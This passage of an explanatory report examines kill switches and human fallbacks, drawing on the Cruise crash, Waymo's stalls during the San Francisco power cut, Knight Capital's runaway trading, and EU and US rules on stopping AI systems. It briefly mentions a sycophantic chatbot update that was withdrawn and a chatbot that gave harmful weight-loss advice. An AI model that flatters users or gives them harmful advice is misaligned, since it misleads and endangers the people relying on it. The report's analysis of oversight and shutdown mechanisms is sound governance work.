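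California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, for reasons that included both the crash and what the company had told it. Cruise says the department accused it of failing to disclose, at a meeting the morning after the crash, that the car had pulled forward and dragged the woman. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had probably played the full video, but that a poor internet connection may have hidden the dragging and that nobody from Cruise mentioned it aloud. The closest anyone seems to have come was saying that the car had gone to a minimal risk condition.

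Cruise paused its driverless fleet nationwide on 26 October and filed a recall report on 2 November. The official notice, Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), followed on 7 November. It covered 950 units of the driving software, all estimated to have the defect. Cruise or General Motors owned all the cars, so there were no outside owners to notify. Cruise installed the update on its supervised test cars and promised to install it on every driverless car before returning it to service.

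### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

Waymo's cars sent a request to a person before moving, as Koopman recommends for collisions. But the power cut led many of them to send requests at around the same time.

The trouble began with a fire at an electricity substation. The power cut affected 130,000 customers at one point, nearly a third of the city, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark along major routes. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, but that a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that its choice is the safest. Those staff advise the car but don't drive it, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

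The system worked at first, and the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But requests built up as the cars met more dark signals. The Voice of San Francisco reports that by evening the checks were increasingly overloading the system, and Waymo told a city hearing that some cars had stayed stopped at junctions as a result.

*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials, citing Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Video played at the hearing showed fire engines and buses stuck behind Waymo cars. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars directly hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the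 substation fire that had caused the outage.

Waymo blamed the gridlock mainly on the scale of the power cut and the number of dark signals, which is plausible. Local rail services had to cut back too. But the stalled cars made things worse for everyone else. Some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology. Remote staff who deal with each car separately may then struggle to clear a jam, because they have to free particular cars before others can move.

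Stopping the service also took care, because cutting the power to every car would have left them all standing in the road. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, said he had phoned Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road after hearing that they were blocking emergency vehicles. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves.

### How a team of people falls behind

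A surge in requests can quickly overwhelm human backup. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a remote team can clear 100 requests a minute and normally receives 60. A power cut raises the number to 300, so the team falls behind by 200 each minute. After ten minutes, 2,000 requests are waiting, and a new one will take 20 minutes to reach the front of the queue. If the team then goes back to receiving 60 requests a minute, the backlog shrinks by only 40 a minute and takes another 50 minutes to clear, so the delays end an hour after the surge began.

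A fleet of cars behaves a little differently, because a car waiting for an answer sends no new requests. Suppose each of 1,000 cars asks for help once every 3 minutes and 20 seconds while it is moving, which again gives 300 requests a minute at the start. As cars stop, the requests slow down, and the backlog levels off when about 333 cars are moving and 667 are stuck in the road. The moving cars then send 100 requests a minute, which is the most the team can answer, and each stuck car waits nearly seven minutes.

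| Change | Cars stuck at any time |
|---|---|
| None | 667 |
| Twice as many staff, or half as many requests from each car | 333 |
| Three times as many staff, or a third as many requests | Close to none |

Extra staff and fewer requests work equally well in this model, but extra staff would sit idle on most days, and Waymo would need more of them each time it added cars. Waymo chose to reduce the requests, which it had introduced as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It began sending the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to improve its emergency plans and update its training for police and fire crews.

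Each check Waymo removes takes away a chance for a person to catch a mistake. Whether that matters depends on how often staff told a car not to go, which isn't in Waymo's post. If they almost always approved, the checks added little safety on an ordinary day and caused a lot of trouble in a power cut. In January 2026, Waymo also declined to tell state regulators how many cars had stalled or when, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

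Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argued that the power cut showed a need to regulate how companies use remote help, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). A regulator could require a rule for what a car does when nobody answers its request for help. After 30 seconds, for example, the car might treat the junction as a four-way stop and proceed when it is clear, or turn into a side street and park. The regulator could also limit each company's cars on the road to the number its staff could handle in an emergency. Koopman had gone further after the Cruise crash, arguing that a safety driver in each car would have prevented or reduced many mass strandings. Safety drivers would remove the wait for remote help, but companies would lose most of the commercial benefit of driverless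 taxis.

### Similar trouble in 2026

Waymo cars blocked San Francisco streets again on 4 July 2026, when dozens became stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Fewer requests for confirmation wouldn't have helped a car with an empty battery, so a fleet needs a plan for crowds as well as power cuts.

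Lurie then asked California's transport secretary for statewide standards on driverless cars during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Later in July, Pho's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026) reported on proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

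Waymo acted earlier when a storm flooded streets on 18 November. It tracked the storm, reduced its fleet in advance and paused service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several cars still got stuck and caused traffic jams. Even so, taking cars off the road before trouble starts is a better use of a kill switch than waiting for a call from the mayor, because fewer cars can get stuck at once.

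### What carries over to software features

A company can usually switch off a text feature without putting anyone in physical danger, whereas a stopped robotaxi can block an ambulance and may need to be towed. The pharmacy chain therefore has much less reason than a robotaxi company to hesitate, and it can normally hide its question box first and investigate afterwards.

This is less true of an AI agent that acts on a user's behalf. Suppose the chain's feature also managed repeat prescriptions, and the kill switch stopped it after it had cancelled a customer's old order but before it had placed the new one. The customer might run out of tablets. An automatic clean-up could make matters worse if the agent had misunderstood what went wrong, as the Cruise car did. Returning to an earlier version is not always safe either. In 2012, a software rollback increased the trading firm Knight Capital's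 losses. The chain should decide in advance which tasks the agent may finish, which it should undo and which it should leave untouched until a person has looked at them.

Simultaneous failure is a problem for software features as well as robotaxis, and it is often worse for software features. Every copy of a program reacts to the same trigger in the same way, whereas human drivers who hesitate at a traffic light that is out do so at different moments and for their own reasons. A fault in the chain's model could send all 42,000 questions an hour to the fallback at once.

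Testing one copy at a time won't reveal this problem. A single Waymo car at a dark junction would probably have passed any test, since it would have requested help, received an answer within seconds and driven on. The chain could test the handover to a pharmacist a hundred times, one customer at a time, and never see a queue. Before the launch, it should simulate a shutdown at the busiest hour and count how many customers are still waiting after ten minutes. If the pharmacists can't keep up, the app could give the people most at risk priority on the phone line and show everyone else the leaflets.

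## Knight Capital and the legal duty to be able to stop

On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital bought and sold shares for about 45 minutes before anyone stopped it. The unwanted trades cost the firm more than $460 million. Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system from the market, whereas Cruise and Waymo had planned how their cars would stop. EU law now requires trading firms to have a kill function. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will also require some AI systems to have a way to be stopped, but this requirement won't cover most chatbots and search features.

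### How old code traded for 45 minutes

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock markets, described the failure in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. The firm accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems, SMARS, split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges until it had traded the full amount.

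SMARS still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had a counter that stopped it sending orders once it had traded enough shares. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't test Power Peg again. From then on, if anything activated Power Peg, it would keep sending orders without limit.

In July 2012, Knight prepared SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. Engineers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once turned Power Peg on. They installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the work. The staged installation gave no early warning because the programme didn't start until 1 August.

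The first warnings came at 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened. An internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When trading began, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and sent orders continuously. SMARS made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders, at a rate of nearly 1,500 trades a second. Another part of Knight's system had recorded the customers' orders as complete, but that information never reached SMARS.

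Senior staff noticed large holdings building up in one account as soon as the market opened. They couldn't quickly tell where the holdings came from, because the account collected trades from several sources. Engineers searched for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so Power Peg started on those servers too. The pharmacy chain would make a similar mistake if it restored an old model but kept the new instructions.

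Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Its trades affected other investors too. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume while the price moved by more than 10%.

### What a kill switch would have had to cut off

Knight needed to be able to disconnect SMARS from the exchanges on all eight servers at once, without first finding out which server was faulty, and to cancel any orders still waiting at the exchanges. The switch for doing this should have been outside SMARS, so that a fault in SMARS couldn't disable it. A switch for the new feature would not have been enough, because the new code was working. Knight's customers could presumably have sent their orders through other brokers while SMARS was disconnected.

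No switch could have undone the trades already made, so speed mattered. The account where the shares piled up had a limit of $2 million, but no software enforced it. If the unwanted holdings grew steadily to their total of $6.65 billion, they passed that limit in less than a second. An automatic stop at the limit would have prevented almost all of the loss. If the loss also grew steadily, a person who disconnected SMARS after five minutes would have kept it to about $51 million.

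Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, so it knew how to build them. It had also had a warning in October 2011, when it accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed the system involved but didn't broadly review whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

### Trading rules before and after the failure

The American market access rule, SEC Rule 15c3-5, was already in force. The SEC adopted it in November 2010, and firms had to start complying in July 2011. The rule requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls "reasonably designed" to block orders that exceed a set financial limit or appear to be mistakes or duplicates. Brokers must review these controls every year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply.

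Knight's staff had reviewed its controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule, but the review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2013, Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

The SEC based its order on the broader duty to manage risk and didn't cite any explicit requirement for a kill switch. It found that Knight's engineers had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. In *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the law firm WilmerHale drew the more specific lesson that other brokers should have controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

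The European rule, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), is dated 19 July 2016, almost four years after Knight's failure. Article 12 requires firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues they use. In 2017 ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, said that firms don't have to connect all their systems to a single button.

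The regulation also has a release gate. *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017), in the copy kept by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), requires a firm to have clear methods for testing an algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it, and requires a designated person to authorise the release. A companion regulation, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), also kept by the FCA, requires trading venues to have policies on their members' kill functions and on suspending members' access, so a venue may be able to cut off a firm that can't stop its own trading.

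Cancelling unexecuted orders wouldn't have been enough at Knight, because SMARS would have replaced them within moments. A firm also has to block new orders. But the European duty is at least easy to check, since an inspector can ask a firm to show that it can cancel all its unexecuted orders.

### What the AI Act will require of high-risk systems

The heaviest duties in the EU's 2024 AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, which could seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. These include software that screens job applicants and some AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. If a software company in Munich sells a system that ranks job applicants to an employer in Dublin, the software company is the provider and the employer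 is the deployer.

The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the software company to test the system before selling it, against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. For example, the company might decide that equally qualified men and women must reach the shortlist at rates within two percentage points of each other. This is close to a blocking test, because the article also requires the remaining risk to be acceptable. But the company chooses the threshold, which only has to be appropriate to the system's purpose, so a careless company could allow a gap of ten points and argue that this was appropriate.

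The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the employer's staff be able to ignore or reverse a ranking, and to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The Cruise crash showed why the safe state matters. Here it might mean holding back every automatic rejection and passing the applications to recruiters. The duty applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article sets no time limit for stopping.

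**Backup and fail-safe plans in Article 15.** High-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The European Commission's *Article 15* says that companies "may" achieve this through technical redundancy, which "may" include backup or fail-safe plans, so neither kind of plan is compulsory. DATUREX's *Recital 75* reproduces the Act's explanation that a fail-safe plan lets a system safely interrupt its operation when it detects an anomaly or goes outside set limits. An enforced limit on Knight's account would have interrupted its trading in this way.

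**Withdrawal by the provider.** The European Commission's *Article 20* requires the software company to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system if it has reason to think the system breaks the Act. It must also tell the employers who use the system. Because the duty applies once the company has "reason to consider" that there is a breach, it can't wait for proof, even if it is still debating whether a bad result amounts to one.

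**Suspension by the deployer under Article 26.** The Dublin employer must monitor the system and assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it. If it has reason to think normal use may endanger people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. It doesn't need the supplier's agreement to suspend use. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the financial rules that already apply to them.

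Together these articles cover testing, a means of stopping the system and the duty to use it, but they are much weaker on fallbacks. None of the five requires the employer to rehearse a shutdown or to have enough recruiters ready to read the applications once the system stops.

### When the duties begin

None of these five articles applies yet. The EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026.

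| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The first group was due to start on 2 August 2026, so the delay is 16 months. Except for systems meant for public authorities, those already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. If the Munich company sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design without meeting these duties.

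That exemption is reasonable for a machine that stays the same for ten years, but it is harder to apply to software whose model may change every few months. If regulators treat a new model as a significant change, the exemption will soon end for most AI products. If they don't, a company could replace much of what determines the system's behaviour and remain exempt.

### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

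Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to act against general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model, according to the Commission's *Article 93*. A developer that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported in August.

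This works more like a product recall than a kill switch. Before making a request, the EU's AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and if the developer promises to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make the promise binding. This process could suit a model that helps people build weapons, where the evidence may take months to assess. It would have been too slow for the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which OpenAI withdrew within days.

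Withdrawing a model would also affect every product built on it. The pharmacy chain could lose its question-answerer because of a risk unrelated to medicines. This is another reason for the chain to have a second model or a leaflet search ready.

### Voluntary guidance and federal rules in the United States

The main American guidance is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in January 2023 and is now revising. It is broader than the EU's stop duties but isn't binding. A NIST companion document describes it as "for voluntary use", and NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) warns that the listed actions aren't a checklist.

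One item, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MANAGE-2.4*, calls for mechanisms and assigned responsibilities to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or results are inconsistent with their intended use. This would cover Tessa's weight-loss advice. Under other items, organisations should consider workable alternatives that don't use AI and have procedures for recovering from unforeseen risks, according to Mondaq's *Implementing the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. A company that followed all three would have a kill switch, somebody responsible for it and probably a fallback.

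Federal agencies have firmer duties when they use AI themselves. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is the basis for decisions on matters such as civil rights, housing, credit, employment or health, according to ML Strategies (2025). The memorandum requires agencies to test such systems before deployment, to have a plan to stop using a system that performs badly until they have fixed it, and to stop altogether if they can't properly reduce the risk.

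Agencies can waive the memorandum's minimum practices for a system, but must publicly report the waiver and justify it, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. This is sensible for cases where stopping would do more harm than continuing, provided waivers stay rare. Like Article 26 of the AI Act, the memorandum puts the duty to stop on the organisation using the system, but it doesn't apply to a private company's chatbot.

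Three major proposals in Congress would let the government block dangerous frontier models, but none had become law by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*.

### What remains for an ordinary chatbot or search feature

Most AI features aren't high-risk under the AI Act. The Act doesn't treat a chatbot as high-risk just because millions of people use it. The European Commission (2025) repeated an estimate that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements, but the estimate dates from when the Commission proposed the Act, before ChatGPT existed, so it is a poor guide to today's market.

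An ordinary chatbot must disclose that it isn't human, and providers must mark AI-generated content as artificial. These duties help users judge what they read, but they don't require a company to be able to switch anything off.

A stronger duty, limited to sexual images and similar material, took effect on 2 December 2026. The amended Act bans AI systems that can foreseeably produce realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards. These must reliably prevent such material and correct reported misuse. An image generator therefore needs a way to block abuse after launch, whether or not it counts as high-risk.

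Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, also requires very large search engines to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Under the amended AI Act, these duties are the starting point for judging AI features built into such search engines. The table applies these rules to earlier cases as if each had happened in the EU in December 2026.

| Case | Most relevant duty | Would it require the company to switch the feature off? |
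|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's sycophantic update | Tell users that they are talking to an AI | No, unless the Commission intervened against the model |
| AI Overviews on liver tests | Assess and reduce the search engine's risks | Not automatically, though it could be one way to reduce the risk |
| Apple's false news summaries | At most, mark the text as AI-generated | No |
| Meta's Instagram tool | Prevent intimate images made without consent | Not for an ordinary picture of an actor |

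The AI Office supervises AI features in very large search engines, as well as most chatbots whose developer also made the underlying model. It can inspect companies, order them to correct breaches and impose fines, but only to enforce existing duties. If the Act doesn't require a news summariser to have a kill switch, the AI Office can't punish its maker for not having one.

A feature's purpose can change its legal status. If the pharmacy chain's app only explains official leaflets, it is probably not high-risk. If it calculates a dose for a particular child, it may count as a medical device, and if that device needs an outside assessment, the high-risk duties will apply from August 2028. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants can also take on the duties of a high-risk provider. The chatbot's developer would normally have to share technical documents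 and known faults with the employer, unless it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

### The objections on cost and vagueness

Companies object that duties like these are expensive and too vague to follow. In its July amendments, the EU accepted part of the argument about cost. It acknowledged that the burden was heavier than expected because the technical standards explaining how to comply were late and national authorities weren't ready. Without those standards, a company may pay for tests and documents that later turn out to be wrong. Delaying the duties was a reasonable response, though it leaves people without protection for longer.

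Being able to stop software that runs on a company's own servers is one of the cheaper requirements, since a feature flag is enough. Staffing costs more, because keeping one pharmacist on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time jobs. A small company could reduce that cost by switching the feature off at night, or by using an automatic trigger that hides the feature until morning.

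The objection about vagueness is stronger. The Act uses words such as "appropriate", "proportionate" and "as resilient as possible", which two honest companies could interpret very differently. Knight's experience shows the danger of such wording. The American rule required "reasonably designed" controls, and Knight's staff reviewed a list of controls and decided they were good enough.

The usual defence of a vague duty is that one law has to cover very different products, and a threshold that suits a recruitment tool would not suit a medical device. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* argues that the duties should depend on how severe and how uncertain a risk is, as they do in other safety regulation, and proposes tests for deciding what counts as appropriate. Regulators can also clarify a vague duty through enforcement. In its order, the SEC told brokers that they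 should have a second person check new code and link financial limits to an automatic stop, but this guidance came only after Knight had lost $460 million.

The reply is more convincing about testing than about stopping. Acceptable error rates have to vary between products, but a duty to be able to stop can be short and precise, as the EU's rule for trading firms shows. Regulators could write a similar rule for any AI feature with, say, more than a million users. It would require the company to be able to withdraw the feature from everyone within an hour, to name the people allowed to do it, and to test the switch twice a year.

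Such a rule may be more useful for chatbots than for trading firms. Knight lost more than 38 times its penalty, so a trading firm already has a strong financial reason to stop quickly. A company may lose little when its chatbot gives users bad medical advice, and could lose more by switching off a popular feature. Apple's news summaries would have failed the one-hour test, because the company could turn them off only through a system update.
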